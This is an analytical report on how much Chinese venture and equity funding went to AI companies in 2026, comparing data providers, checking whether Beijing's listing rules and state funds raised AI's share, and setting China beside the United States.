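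DealStreetAsia's *Startup funding in Greater China in H1 surpasses all of 2025* reports $12.7 billion for AI start-ups in the first half. That total is low partly because it excludes robots, which are listed separately as embodied AI. For April to June, the article reports $8.6 billion for AI and $5.6 billion for embodied AI, out of $26.7 billion for all start-ups. AI's share of that quarter is 32% without robots and 53% with them, if the two categories don't overlap. The $8.6 billion looks low, since DeepSeek's $7.4 billion round would leave only $1.2 billion for the other 161 AI deals. DealStreetAsia may have left out some or all of that round.

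| Provider | Period in 2026 | What it counts as AI | AI total | Share of its own total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT Juzi | January–June | Private rounds with an AI tag, including robots and chips | 307.7 billion yuan | 48.6% |
| 21st Century Business Herald | January–June | AI and its applications, with some sales by listed companies | about 227 billion yuan | no matching total |
| Zhidongxi | January–June | Rounds of at least 100 million yuan, from a narrower range of companies | about 126 billion yuan | no matching total |
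| DealStreetAsia | January–June | AI start-ups, with robots listed separately | $12.7 billion | 27% |
| PitchBook | 1 January–12 April | Venture deals by AI companies in any industry | $9.1 billion | 38% |

Data providers differ less on AI's share of financing than on the amount AI companies raised, because a provider that records fewer deals usually records fewer of every kind. PitchBook's AI total is about a fifth of IT Juzi's, but its AI share is 38%, compared with IT Juzi's 48.6%.

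### A false share of 95%

That protection disappears when the two halves of the fraction come from different providers. IT Juzi's AI total for the first half is $44.7 billion in Hu's conversion. DealStreetAsia's total for all start-ups in Greater China is $46.8 billion for the same six months:

44.7 ÷ 46.8 = 0.955, or about 95%

The calculation can't be right, even though it looks cautious because the period matches and Greater China is larger than the mainland. It would leave only $2.1 billion for every other start-up in mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan over half a year. According to DealStreetAsia, megadeals raised $19.3 billion from April to June, and just under 60% of that went to AI and robots. Start-ups in other fields, such as electric vehicles, health and space, raised the remaining $7.7 billion or more in that quarter from megadeals alone.

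The error comes from using a mismatched denominator. IT Juzi's total for all companies is 633 billion yuan (about $94 billion), twice DealStreetAsia's. Dividing each source's AI total by its own total for all companies gives an AI share of 48.6% for IT Juzi and 27% for DealStreetAsia.

A result of 95% is high enough to make a reader suspicious. The same mistake is harder to notice when dividing Zhidongxi's 126 billion yuan (about $18.8 billion) by DealStreetAsia's $46.8 billion, because the result, 40%, looks plausible.

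## How 2026 compares with earlier years

AI companies took about a fifth of Chinese venture investment in 2024 and 2025, so a share of nearly half is recent. PitchBook has the longest series from a single provider. Tng and George use it to follow AI deals back to 2016 and give figures for AI's share of the total from 2023.

| Year | Raised by AI companies | AI deals | AI share | Raised by all other companies |
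|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $5.6 billion | 687 | – | – |
| 2017 | $11.5 billion | 932 | – | – |
| 2018 | $17.9 billion | 1,085 | – | – |
| 2019 | $10.6 billion | 962 | – | – |
| 2020 | $16.5 billion | 958 | – | – |
| 2021 | $23.3 billion | 1,408 | – | – |
| 2022 | $12.1 billion | 1,170 | – | – |
| 2023 | $7.8 billion | 1,019 | 11.7% | $58.9 billion |
| 2024 | $11.0 billion | 917 | 20.5% | $42.7 billion |
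| 2025 | $10.5 billion | 1,013 | 19.6% | $43.1 billion |
| 2026, to 12 April | $9.1 billion | 286 | 38.1% | $14.8 billion |

The last column is calculated from the amount AI companies raised and their share of the total. In 2023, for example, AI companies raised $7.8 billion, which was 11.7% of about $66.7 billion, so other companies raised $58.9 billion.

Chinese AI companies raised more than twice as much in 2021 as in 2025. Early-stage investment fell from $10.4 billion to $3.3 billion, which accounts for over half of the decline. Despite the lower total, AI's share of equity financing in 2025 was well above its 2023 level.

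### Two ways for a share to rise

The AI share of equity financing can rise because AI companies raise more or because other companies raise less. Suppose AI companies raise 10 billion yuan and all other companies raise 90 billion, so the AI share is 10%. The share doubles to 20% if AI companies raise 22.5 billion and the others still raise 90 billion, in which case total financing grows. It also doubles if AI companies still raise 10 billion and the others raise only 40 billion, in which case total financing halves.

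Between 2023 and 2025, PitchBook's data show that AI companies raised $2.7 billion more and other companies raised about $16 billion less. Together, these changes increased the AI share from 11.7% to 19.6%. Their effects were almost equal, as the AI increase alone would have brought the share to 15.1% and the decline in other funding alone would have brought it to 15.3%.

AI companies raised 55% less in 2025 than in 2021, so their share could only have risen if other companies' fundraising fell even more steeply, and it may not have risen at all. IT Juzi's total for all private rounds fell 47% in two years, from 1,495.5 billion yuan in 2021 to 992.1 billion in 2022 and 796.7 billion in 2023, according to *第三季度创投市场量额齐升 单季投融资超4000亿元* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. If PitchBook's total fell by the same proportion, it was around $125 billion in 2021, which would put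 the AI share that year near 19%. This estimate is rough because it applies one provider's trend to another's data, but it suggests that the AI share fell sharply after 2021 and had only returned to its 2021 level by 2025.

IT Juzi's total for the first half of 2026 was about 633 billion yuan, compared with an average of 748 billion per half-year in 2021. AI companies raised 307.7 billion of the 2026 total, and all other companies raised about 325 billion. The newspaper's 2021 total doesn't separate out AI companies, so dividing the change since then between AI and other companies requires a guess at AI companies' share that year. The table uses 10% and 20%.

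| Assumed AI share in 2021 | Share if only AI companies' fundraising had changed | Share if only other companies' fundraising had changed | Actual share, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 19% | 48.6% |
| 20% | 34% | 32% | 48.6% |

If the guess that AI companies had a 20% share in 2021 is right, their fundraising per half-year has since doubled, from 150 billion yuan to 308 billion, while other companies' fundraising has fallen 46%. If the 10% guess is right, AI fundraising has quadrupled and other companies' has fallen by about half. In either case, the growth in AI fundraising alone would have raised the share to about a third. It reached nearly half because other companies also raised far less than in 2021.

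### The jump in 2026

The decline elsewhere explains much less of the change over the past year. 窦 reports Zero2IPO figures showing that AI investment rose 185.4% to more than 110 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, while total investment rose only 15.4% to 234.4 billion. These growth rates imply about 39 billion of AI investment and 203 billion in total a year earlier, so the AI share rose from about 19% to 47%.

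Fundraising by non-AI companies fell 24%, from about 165 billion yuan to 124 billion. If it had stayed at 165 billion, the AI share would still have reached 40%. If AI companies had raised no more than the year before, the decline elsewhere would have lifted their share only to 24%. So at least three-quarters of the increase in the AI share came from AI companies raising more.

DealStreetAsia's count of start-up funding in Greater China shows an even bigger jump. Start-ups raised $46.8 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $46.3 billion in all of 2025. DealStreetAsia reports that the half-year total was 129.7% higher than a year earlier, which implies about $20.4 billion in the first half of 2025 and $25.9 billion in the second. Because funding was already recovering before 2026, the increase from the second half of 2025 was smaller, at 81%.

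AI start-ups raised $12.7 billion of the $46.8 billion, 11.3 times what they raised in the first half of 2025, according to DealStreetAsia. The multiple is so large partly because they raised only about $1.1 billion in that earlier period. The $12.7 billion is 3.6 times the roughly $3.5 billion they raised in all of 2025.

### Why PitchBook's April figures look flat

Fortune wrote on 19 May that Chinese AI investment had settled at around $10 billion to $11 billion a year since 2024, well below the 2021 peak. This is a fair description of 2024 and 2025. The $9.1 billion for 2026 covers only 102 days, or 28% of the year, so investment seems flat on a chart that shows it beside full-year totals. At that pace, AI companies would raise about $33 billion in 2026, well above the 2021 record.

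The number of deals, however, was flat. There were 286 deals in 102 days, a pace of about 1,020 a year, which is almost exactly the 2025 figure. The average AI deal was worth three times as much as in 2025, but the median rose much less, from $5.6 million to $7.4 million, so a few very large rounds explain most of the increase. The largest, $2 billion for the smart-glasses maker Rokid in January, raises the AI share from about 32% to 38% by itself, which is a good reason to be cautious about a share measured over such a short period.

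PitchBook's cut-off also came just before the largest rounds of the half-year. According to Fortune, DeepSeek was first reported to be raising money in mid-April, at a valuation of $10 billion. By 6 May, the reported valuation was $45 billion to $50 billion, with up to $7.35 billion to be raised. In May, Moonshot, StepFun and other Chinese model developers raised more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), according to state broadcaster CCTV. If DeepSeek's $7.4 billion round had closed by 12 April, PitchBook's AI share would have been about 53%.

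PitchBook's later *2026 APAC Private Capital Outlook* (Tan, Tng and George, 2026), which has data up to 12 June, says that AI has taken a growing share of Chinese venture investment in 2026, but gives no figure.

The three providers agree that AI companies raised far more in early 2026, but they disagree about everyone else:

| Provider | Periods compared | AI companies | All other companies | AI share |
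|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero2IPO | First quarter of 2025 and of 2026 | 39 → 110 billion yuan | 165 → 124 billion yuan | 19% → 47% |
| DealStreetAsia | First half of 2025 and of 2026 | $1.1 → $12.7 billion | $19.3 → $34.1 billion | 5–6% → 27% |
| PitchBook | All of 2025, and 2026 to 12 April | $29 → $89 million a day | $118 → $145 million a day | 20% → 38% |

Non-AI companies raised less in Zero2IPO's data and more in the other two datasets. One likely reason is that Zero2IPO includes private-equity deals, many of them in older industries. Investors quoted by 窦 say that interest in traditional industries with little new technology has cooled. DealStreetAsia covers only start-ups and counts robot makers as non-AI companies. If it counted them as AI companies, growth in non-AI funding would look weaker.

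This difference matters for judging whether AI companies' rising share came at the expense of other companies. On Zero2IPO's figures, AI companies may have taken money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. On DealStreetAsia's figures, other start-ups raised 77% more than a year earlier but still lost share because AI companies' fundraising grew much faster.

### Is the whole market back to its 2021 level?

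DealStreetAsia's second-quarter total of $26.7 billion is the highest in more than six years and 20% above the quarterly average of about $22.2 billion during the boom of late 2020 and 2021. DealStreetAsia counted a record 714 deals in the first quarter of 2026 and slightly fewer in the second.

IT Juzi's figures are less positive, with a total for the first half of 2026 still 15% below an average half-year in 2021. In KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026), KPMG China partner Zoe Shi similarly compared the half-year with levels last seen in 2022. She considered AI a major driver because so much of the investment, including in robots and chips, is linked to it in some way.

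The number of deals recovered before the amount raised did. 北京商报 reports quarterly counts from IT Juzi that add up to 9,471 deals in 2025, slightly more than the 9,331 in 2021. But companies raised about 244 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025, a third less than in an average quarter of 2021. Large AI rounds made up much of that shortfall in 2026.

### Listings and the low base

Few companies went public on the mainland in 2024 and 2025, so almost any revival in 2026 would produce a high growth rate. The market had become so small that CXMT's listing alone nearly doubled the amount mainland IPOs had raised in the first half of 2026. The same listing would have added 13% to a total of 500 billion yuan.

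The low base also distorts comparisons between quarters. According to DealStreetAsia, which uses Dealogic's data, 74 Greater China companies went public on exchanges worldwide from April to June, 29.8% more than in the first quarter, and raised almost $11.4 billion, 28.5% more. But DealStreetAsia had called the first quarter a significant setback for IPOs, so part of that growth was a recovery from a bad quarter.

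The growth rates imply that companies raised about $8.9 billion in the first quarter, but Gordon reports almost $14 billion for Hong Kong alone. Dealogic may count a Hong Kong listing by a company that already trades on the mainland as a follow-on sale. If so, the quarter could be weak for first-time listings even though it was strong for the Hong Kong exchange.

AI listings were already large in 2021 if AI is defined broadly. PitchBook's list of top AI exits includes three IPOs from that year: the video app Kuaishou, the recruitment platform Kanzhun and Linklogis, which provides software for supply-chain finance. Together they raised about $8.3 billion, more than three times as much as the four AI companies that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. A narrower definition would exclude all three, making 2021 look much weaker and 2026 much more exceptional.

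Exit value, which reflects what companies were worth rather than what they raised, varies even more from year to year. For Chinese AI companies, it was $75.1 billion in 2021, $8.3 billion in 2023 and $25.9 billion in 2026 up to 12 April. The 2026 figure is about three times the 2023 figure and about a third of the 2021 figure, so whether it looks like a boom or a slump depends on the comparison year. Kuaishou, valued at $61.7 billion when it listed, accounted for most of the 2021 peak.

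### From July to September

Companies raised 424.8 billion yuan in private rounds in the third quarter, according to IT Juzi's data in 北京商报. This was 74.3% more than a year earlier and 14% more than the 2021 quarterly average. AI companies raised 112.6 billion yuan and robot makers 54.1 billion, together 39% of the total.

That figure doesn't establish a fall from 48.6% in the first half, because the two figures measure different things. The half-year figure includes every deal that IT Juzi tags as AI, in any industry. The third-quarter figures are grouped by industry, and companies in the largest category, advanced manufacturing, raised 157.5 billion yuan. That category probably includes makers of AI chips and other equipment. If AI suppliers raised about a quarter of its money, AI's third-quarter share by the half-year measure was still about 48.6%.

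AI and robot companies raised more than 400 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, 212% more than in the same months of 2025, according to Zero2IPO figures summarized by the technology news site 钛媒体 in *前三季度中国股权投资市场投资超9300亿元，AI与机器人领域投资暴涨超200%*. All companies together raised 936.4 billion yuan, up 27.5%. The share that went to AI and robot companies therefore rose from about 17% to about 43%.

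Subtracting the first quarter leaves roughly 290 billion yuan for AI and robots out of 702 billion for April to September, or 41%, down from 47% in the first quarter. Some of the drop could come from rounding or from deals that Zero2IPO recorded late. Including robots doesn't explain the drop, because a wider category should give a higher share. AI companies still raised more per quarter than at the start of the year, about 145 billion yuan compared with 110 billion. Their share fell because other companies' fundraising grew faster, from 124 billion yuan in the first quarter to an average of about 206 billion in the next two.

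Technology shares then fell. CXMT's market value dropped from more than 4 trillion yuan at the end of July to about 2 trillion in late November, according to *头部创投机构展望2027年* (梁, 2026). Companies that list later may have to sell their shares for less. Kuang Ziping, who founded the venture firm Qiming, told an investors' conference in December that the fall had not yet affected private funding rounds. He thinks start-ups may raise money less often, and at lower valuations, in early 2027.

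## Whether Beijing's measures raised the share

The press reports of August 2026 gave Beijing much of the credit for the high AI share. Put as an argument, the claim has four steps:

1. Mythos, the Anthropic model that Chinese officials could not get, alarmed Beijing.
2. Beijing responded by easing its listing rules and adding state money.
3. Investors then put more money into AI companies.
4. Without the measures, AI companies would have received a smaller share of equity financing.

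Officials were clearly worried by August. It is harder to show that this worry prompted Beijing's support for AI companies, because Beijing had been widening that support for more than a year before Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026.

| Date | Measure | Before or after Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | National AI fund of 60 billion yuan | Before |
| June 2025 | Securities regulator extends the fifth listing standard to AI in principle and starts a pilot of preliminary reviews | Before |
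| Late 2025 | National venture guidance fund of 100 billion yuan | Before |
| December 2025 | Detailed fifth-standard rules for rocket companies | Before |
| March 2026 | Five-year plan that backs general and industry-specific AI models | Before |
| 17 June 2026 | Detailed fifth-standard rules for AI model developers | After |
| 23 July 2026 | Shanghai's package of funds and listing support | After |

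### Easier listings

The fifth listing standard lets a company without profits join the STAR Market if it meets market value and technology requirements. Wu Qing, chair of the China Securities Regulatory Commission, told a forum in Shanghai on 17 June that the commission would extend the standard to developers of large AI models, according to Global Times' *China's top securities regulator to expand support for IPOs in AI field* (2026). The Shanghai exchange published the details the same day.

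The standard dates from 2019. 王 counts 20 companies that had listed under it by mid-2025, all of them developers of new drugs. A drug company needed permission for phase 2 trials of at least one core product. AI models don't go through clinical trials, so the exchange needed another sign of progress. Shen gives the market-value test, and the other tests come from the guideline issued by 上海证券交易所 (the Shanghai exchange).

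| Test | What the company must show |
|---|---|
| Market value | An expected value of at least 4 billion yuan |
| Business | A main business in developing its own large AI models, or in model services or applications |
| Technology | Breakthroughs in core technology, with a clear technical advantage and major research results, or the lead role in a key national AI project |
| Product | At least one large-model product already launched and in large-scale use at the time of application |
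| Approvals | Any state approvals, assessments and registrations that the law requires for its models |
| Prospects | A leading position in its field, a large market and a definite plan for making money |

The exchange sets a numerical threshold only for market value, so reviewers have a lot of discretion over the other tests. A company can support its claim to good technology with its models' rankings over the past year in Chinese and foreign evaluations. To show large-scale use, it can cite users, devices, recent model calls or downloads. According to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Issues Review Guidelines on the Application of the Fifth Set* (2026), the exchange treats a launched and widely used model as strong evidence that the business can work commercially.

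The rule lets companies sell shares to the public sooner, though it doesn't itself provide funding. It may also encourage private funding rounds before they list. In its drafting note, the Shanghai Stock Exchange calls investment by experienced professional institutions an important factor in judging a company's standing, so a lab that hopes to list has an extra reason to bring in well-known funds first.

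Some loss-making labs could probably have listed without the new rule. The STAR Market's fourth standard also has no profit test. It requires an expected market value of 3 billion yuan and annual revenue of 300 million yuan, and Zhipu's revenue in 2025 was 724 million yuan. The new rule matters most to companies with good models and very little revenue.

Under preliminary review, which the commission introduced as a pilot in June 2025, the exchange examines a draft application in private, and the company files publicly only after answering the first questions. This shortens the public stage and keeps sensitive technical details from competitors for longer. The memory-chip maker CXMT was the first company to use it, and its application became public at the end of December 2025. CXMT went on to raise 66.6 billion yuan, so no other listing measure covered nearly as much fundraising. But CXMT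 had 50.8 billion yuan of revenue in a single quarter and would surely have listed without the pilot, though the pilot may have brought the date forward. Both the pilot and the application came before Mythos.

Shanghai's package of 23 July came from the city government. Nurmamat (2026) describes plans for funds that would pool money from state-owned companies, government funds and private investors to develop "choke point" technologies, for which China depends on foreign suppliers. The city also wants to attract yuan held outside the mainland through its Qualified Foreign Limited Partner programme, which lets foreign investors put money into private funds in China. It promised more help for unprofitable technology companies that want to list. Most of these measures were still only planned in July, and they are unlikely to have moved much money before the press reported the AI share in August.

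### State funds

State money reaches AI companies through several layers of funds. Wang, who interviewed Chinese investors and start-up employees, gives the clearest account in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. The 60-billion-yuan national AI fund, which two ministries set up in January 2025, targets young companies across the AI supply chain, from computing power and data to robots and self-driving cars. The 100-billion-yuan venture guidance fund invests less directly. A national company puts money into three regional funds, which put it into smaller funds. Private venture firms usually run these smaller funds and choose the companies. Beijing hopes this will draw a trillion yuan of regional and private money into its priority sectors over the fund's lifetime.

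AI is only one of those sectors. When Wang wrote, the regional funds had signed more than 25 deals across AI, chips, quantum technology and drugs. From 2000 to 2023, guidance funds put almost a quarter of their capital into AI-related companies.

A rough upper limit for the national AI fund's direct effect is easy to calculate. IT Juzi counted 307.7 billion yuan for AI companies in the first half of 2026, out of about 633 billion for all companies. Suppose that the fund had spent its entire 60 billion yuan on AI companies in those six months, and that without the fund nobody would have invested this money anywhere:

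(307.7 − 60) ÷ (633 − 60) = 0.43, or about 43%

If the 60 billion had gone to companies outside AI, the share would have been 39%. Either figure is about twice AI's share in 2025. In reality, the fund will have spread its spending over several years. Its influence on private investors could be larger than its own spending, but is much harder to measure.

The state was already the main source of capital for Chinese funds before the AI share rose sharply. *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) reports that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the capital committed to private-equity funds in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. These are commitments to funds, so they don't show what fraction of companies' money came from the state. AI's share of venture investment was only about a fifth in 2025, so a large state presence doesn't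 produce a high AI share by itself. The state also has to favour AI over other investments, or private investors have to treat state support for AI as a reason to favour it themselves.

### Limits on foreign capital

Foreign investors took part in deals worth 54.8% of Chinese venture investment in 2018 and roughly 20% in 2023, according to Wang. Dollar funds' share of the money raised by Chinese venture funds fell from nearly 14% in 2021 to barely 1% by early 2025.

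Washington caused much of this. An American order of August 2023, in force since January 2025, bans some American investments in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology and requires investors to report others. Beijing contributed with its 2021 campaign against internet companies. Its investigation of the ride-hailing company Didi, which had just listed in New York, ended with Didi leaving the exchange, and investors could no longer rely on American listings to sell their stakes.

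All of this happened before Mythos and could have raised or lowered the AI share. The American order singles out AI, so on its own it should lower the share. But the loss of foreign money left Chinese companies more dependent on investors who follow Beijing's priorities, which could raise it. Shanghai's July plan for offshore yuan is a small step towards letting foreign money back in.

### The jump came before the response

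AI companies received about 47% of the private money Zero2IPO counted for January to March, compared with about 19% a year earlier. Anthropic announced Mythos a week after that quarter ended, so Beijing's response to it didn't cause the increase. Zhipu had already listed in Hong Kong on 8 January and raised HK$4.3 billion, according to 财经网's *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”，拟募资150亿元* (2026), and three more AI companies listed there the same month.

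The share also did not keep rising afterwards. By Zero2IPO's figures, it was about 41% from April to September, even with robot makers included. It may have fallen further without Beijing's help, but that is a much weaker claim than the one in the press reports.

The share may have stopped rising partly because the measures also supported other industries. On the day the exchange published the rule for model developers, it changed its rules to support companies in quantum technology, biomedicine, hydrogen, nuclear fusion, robotics and 6G, according to Shen. Money that these reforms bring to a fusion start-up, for example, adds to total equity financing and lowers the AI share. The measures could therefore bring AI companies more money without raising their share.

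AI companies raised more than 100 billion yuan in June, which looks like better evidence for the policy, but about half of that was DeepSeek's round. 王 reports that DeepSeek confirmed the round on 16 June, one day before Wu's announcement. The investors had committed their money before the rule existed, though they may well have expected it, since the commission had named AI as a candidate a year earlier and the exchange consulted interested parties while drafting.

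DeepSeek's round fits the date of Mythos itself better. The first reports of the round appeared in mid-April, and DeepSeek's reported valuation had more than quadrupled by early May. Investors may have decided for themselves that a Chinese lab was worth more now that China couldn't get the best American model. In that case, Mythos brought money to Chinese AI, and Beijing's measures had little to do with it. Only the timing supports this, though, and DeepSeek also had its new V4 models to show investors.

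### Was Mythos the reason for the June rule?

The Shanghai Stock Exchange's drafting note instead attributes the rule to the commission's June 2025 reform and the five-year plan published on 13 March 2026. The note doesn't mention Mythos, but this is only weak evidence that Mythos played no part, since an exchange would be unlikely to cite a feared American cyber weapon in a document about listing requirements.

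The rule for rocket companies is stronger evidence. The Shanghai Stock Exchange issued it in December 2025 as Guideline No. 9, and the AI rule is No. 10. The two have the same structure and much of the same wording. The AI rule requires a model developer to have a product in large-scale use, and the rocket rule requires a company to have put a payload into orbit on a medium or large rocket designed with reusable technology. In June 2025 the commission had named three fields: AI, commercial spaceflight and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and flying taxis. The exchange was working through them, so it would have issued an AI rule without Mythos, though perhaps later than June 2026.

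Beijing has responded to foreign AI advances with funding before. Wang describes how it renewed its national chip fund with 204 billion yuan in 2019, after the Go program AlphaGo succeeded, and with 344 billion in 2024, after ChatGPT. Mythos could plausibly have the same effect, but the renewal after ChatGPT took about a year and a half. At that speed, a fund created in response to Mythos would arrive in late 2027.

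### The best case for a policy effect

Mythos is the weakest part of the explanation, and the policy looks more effective without it. If "Beijing's measures" means everything since January 2025, most of them came before the jump in the share, so their timing no longer rules them out as a cause.

Government signals can move private money in China. Wang gives the example of humanoid robots, which the industry ministry named as a potentially disruptive technology in November 2023. Provinces and cities wrote their own robot plans and set up funds. Unitree, little known until then, soon raised almost 1 billion yuan from state and private investors. Within two years China had more than 150 humanoid robot manufacturers, and start-ups raised about 50 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025. Some of these companies would have appeared anyway, because robots were improving everywhere, but the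 product has few buyers, so demand is unlikely to explain all 150.

An easier exit should matter even more to investors than a signal. Many can demand their money back if a company misses its deadline for going public, but a lab without revenue could rarely repay them. A rule that lets such a lab list makes investing in it safer, so investors can pay more for a stake as soon as they expect the rule.

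ModelBest, which makes small AI models that run on phones and in cars, is the nearest thing to a direct test. A person close to the company told 财新网's *端侧模型企业面壁智能启动IPO辅导 最新估值超200亿元* (2026) that news of the coming listing was circulating in early July and that the price of its share options had doubled. On 15 July, four weeks after the rule, ModelBest completed a new round with national funds, centrally owned state companies and carmakers among the investors, according to 智东西's *中国最大端侧模型独角兽，启动IPO* (2026). The order of events is just what the policy story predicts. Large rounds usually take longer than four weeks to negotiate, however, so the investors had probably started talking before the rule came out. (ModelBest had also raised billions of yuan earlier in the year.)

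Faster listing reviews may also have raised the share. Unitree's review was one of the quickest of the year, according to Global Times, and the exchange's listing committee approved the company on 1 June. Two weeks later the committee approved Enflame, an AI chip designer that had lost more than 1 billion yuan in 2025. Both decisions came between Mythos and the new rule. Officials can speed up reviews without announcing it, so a list of published measures could miss part of Beijing's response.

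State investors also led some of the largest AI rounds, as Wang notes, and a state fund was the only outside investor in DeepSeek reported to have received voting rights. Private investors may reasonably think that Beijing won't let a company it has invested in fail for lack of a permit or a listing. No one knows how much extra money that belief brings in.

### Other explanations

DeepSeek changed investors' view of Chinese AI in January 2025, when it released a model that came close to the best American ones and had cost far less to train. Timing is also a problem for this "DeepSeek effect" as an explanation for 2026, because most investors would have had to wait a year to act on it. AI's share of venture investment in PitchBook's data was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2024. On DealStreetAsia's figures, AI start-ups raised $1.1 billion in the first half of 2025 and about $2.4 billion in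 the second, but the increase was small next to the $12.7 billion that followed.

Hong Kong's recovery could explain why they waited. No independent Chinese model developer was publicly traded until Zhipu and MiniMax listed in January 2026, so nobody knew what the public would pay for one. By mid-February Zhipu's shares had risen 320%, and the company was already planning a second listing in Shanghai, according to the Chinese technology news site DoNews. Anyone holding shares in a similar private lab now had a market price to compare it with. This explanation fits the first-quarter jump better than any measure Beijing announced in 2026. Beijing did play a part, since mainland companies need the commission's approval to list in Hong Kong. The commission gave that approval freely, but it was already doing so before Mythos.

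High share prices also directly increase the amount a company raises from each share it sells. Zhipu's market value passed HK$1 trillion on 22 June, after it released a model that ranked second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a web-development test (Feng, 2026, *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release*). Three weeks later, the company sold 19.78 million new shares in Hong Kong at HK$1,588 each, raising HK$31.4 billion, or about $4 billion (每日经济新闻, 2026, *智谱：完成配售新H股募资约314亿港元*). At its January IPO price of HK$116.20, the same shares would have brought in HK$2.3 billion.

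In September Zhipu sold slightly more shares than in July, 21.97 million, but received half as much, HK$15.7 billion, because the price had fallen to HK$714 a share. 第一财经's *智谱：完成配售新H股及发行201.4亿元零息可换股债券* (2026) reports that the company also issued 20.14 billion yuan of convertible bonds, which are debt until their holders exchange them for shares. No change in Chinese policy explains why Zhipu's share price fell by more than half between July and September.

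Demand for chips is a good explanation for the money that AI suppliers raised on the exchanges. Enflame expected its revenue in the first half of 2026 to be more than 3.5 times its revenue a year earlier, according to Global Times' *China’s GPU unicorn Enflame Technology gains STAR Market IPO approval* (2026). Iluvatar CoreX, another chip designer, set out to raise HK$7.1 billion in Hong Kong in July, according to Cao's *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements* (2026). Policy contributes to this demand, because Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips and American export controls leave them with fewer alternatives. Demand for chips explains much less of the private share, because large-model companies alone raised 52% of IT Juzi's AI total for the first half.

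Beijing's measures after Mythos probably helped some companies raise money in the summer, but there is no good evidence that they raised the AI share. Hong Kong's listings and the prices that followed probably best explain the timing of the jump. DeepSeek's success had contributed earlier by giving investors a reason to believe in Chinese labs, as had several years of state funding, which kept money in venture funds when foreigners left.

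### What the new rule had produced by December

By early December 2026, no model developer appeared to have completed a listing under the new rule. ModelBest seems to have been the first to try. It became a joint-stock company on 5 August and chose CITIC Securities as its sponsor, according to Gasgoo's *ModelBest Sprints for STAR Market, First On-Device Large Model Stock Awaits Listing* (2026). On 11 August it registered for tutoring, the stage in which an investment bank prepares a company for listing under the local securities regulator's supervision. Caixin's *ModelBest Begins Pre-IPO Tutoring as On-Device AI Competition Heats Up* (2026) said it could become the first model developer to seek a listing under the regime.

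ModelBest fits the rule well. People had downloaded its MiniCPM models more than 43 million times, and its valuation of over 20 billion yuan was five times the minimum, according to 中国基金报's *知名AI独角兽面壁智能，启动IPO* (2026). It hoped to list by year-end. That was ambitious, because even Unitree, whose review was unusually quick, took about two months to go from the committee's approval to its first day of trading, and ModelBest still had to finish tutoring and apply.

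Zhipu was further along. It completed tutoring on 17 June, the day the rule came out, and planned to raise up to 15 billion yuan in Shanghai. MiniMax had announced its Shanghai plans on 31 May. 上海证券报's *科创板第五套标准扩围至大模型企业，智谱、MiniMax“回A”有望提速* predicted that these two would be the first to benefit. But Caixin described ModelBest as potentially the first, which suggests that Zhipu, with its higher revenue, may qualify under another standard. Either way, both companies had decided on Shanghai before the rule came out.

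Even a quick success would have added little to the AI share for 2026. If ModelBest sold new shares at its last known valuation, and those shares made up a quarter of the company after the sale, it would raise about 6.7 billion yuan, or roughly 2% of what AI companies raised privately in the first half. Zhipu's July sale in Hong Kong, where the Shanghai rule doesn't apply, raised about four times as much.

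## How China compares with the United States

AI companies receive a much larger share of venture investment in the United States than in China. PitchBook's data allow the closest comparison, because PitchBook tracks private venture rounds and uses a broad definition of AI in both countries. The table's full-year figures come from the *Q2 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (Stanford, Zheng and Gao, 2026) for the United States and from Tng and George for China.

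| Period | Raised by US AI companies | Raised by Chinese AI companies | US amount ÷ Chinese amount | AI share, US | AI share, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $16.1 billion | $11.5 billion | 1.4 | 17% | – |
| 2019 | $38.3 billion | $10.6 billion | 3.6 | 25% | – |
| 2021 | $121.2 billion | $23.3 billion | 5.2 | 34% | – |
| 2023 | $70.6 billion | $7.8 billion | 9 | 42% | 11.7% |
| 2024 | $115.8 billion | $11.0 billion | 11 | 54% | 20.5% |
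| 2025 | $209.0 billion | $10.5 billion | 20 | 65.5% | 19.6% |
| Early 2026 | $237 billion | $9.1 billion | 26 | 88.8% | 38.1% |

The last row compares American data for the first quarter, from the *Q1 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (Stanford, Zheng and Gao, 2026), with Chinese data that cover twelve more days. The American share for the first half of 2026 was 86%.

PitchBook keeps revising its figures, so a difference of two or three percentage points means little. Its first-quarter edition put the American share for 2025 at 63.5%. For 2024, the American venture-capital association gives 50.9% (NVCA, 2026), while the later data imply about 54%.

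A few giant rounds inflate the American share. The five largest deals of the first quarter, all by companies that PitchBook counts as AI, raised $195.6 billion. Without them, AI's share falls from 88.8% to about 58%. That is still far above the Chinese share, which falls from 38% to 32% without its largest round. By number of deals, where a giant round counts only once, AI companies accounted for 43% of American venture deals in the first half, compared with 17% of Chinese deals up to 12 April.

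IT Juzi's wider count puts AI companies' share of Chinese equity financing at 48.6% for the first half of 2026, close to the American share in 2024. That would put China about two years behind the United States, though the two figures come from different providers.

The gap between the countries narrowed after June. *Global VC Hits $698B Through Q3* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that AI companies raised 82.7% of the $515.8 billion of American venture investment in the first nine months of 2026. Subtracting the first half leaves about $71 billion for AI out of $103 billion in the third quarter, or 69%. In China, AI companies, including robot makers, received about 41% of equity financing from April to September, based on Zero2IPO's figures.

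### Similar shares and very different sums

A high AI share doesn't mean that AI companies raise a lot of money. For example, if companies raise $20 billion in one country in a year and $200 billion in another, and the AI share is 50% in both, AI companies raise $10 billion in the first country and $100 billion in the second.

Between the United States and China, the shares and the totals both differ, and the two differences multiply:

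gap in AI funding = gap in all venture funding × gap in AI share

In early 2026, American companies of all kinds raised $267.2 billion and Chinese companies $23.9 billion, a gap of 11.2 times. The American AI share was 2.33 times the Chinese one:

11.2 × 2.33 = 26

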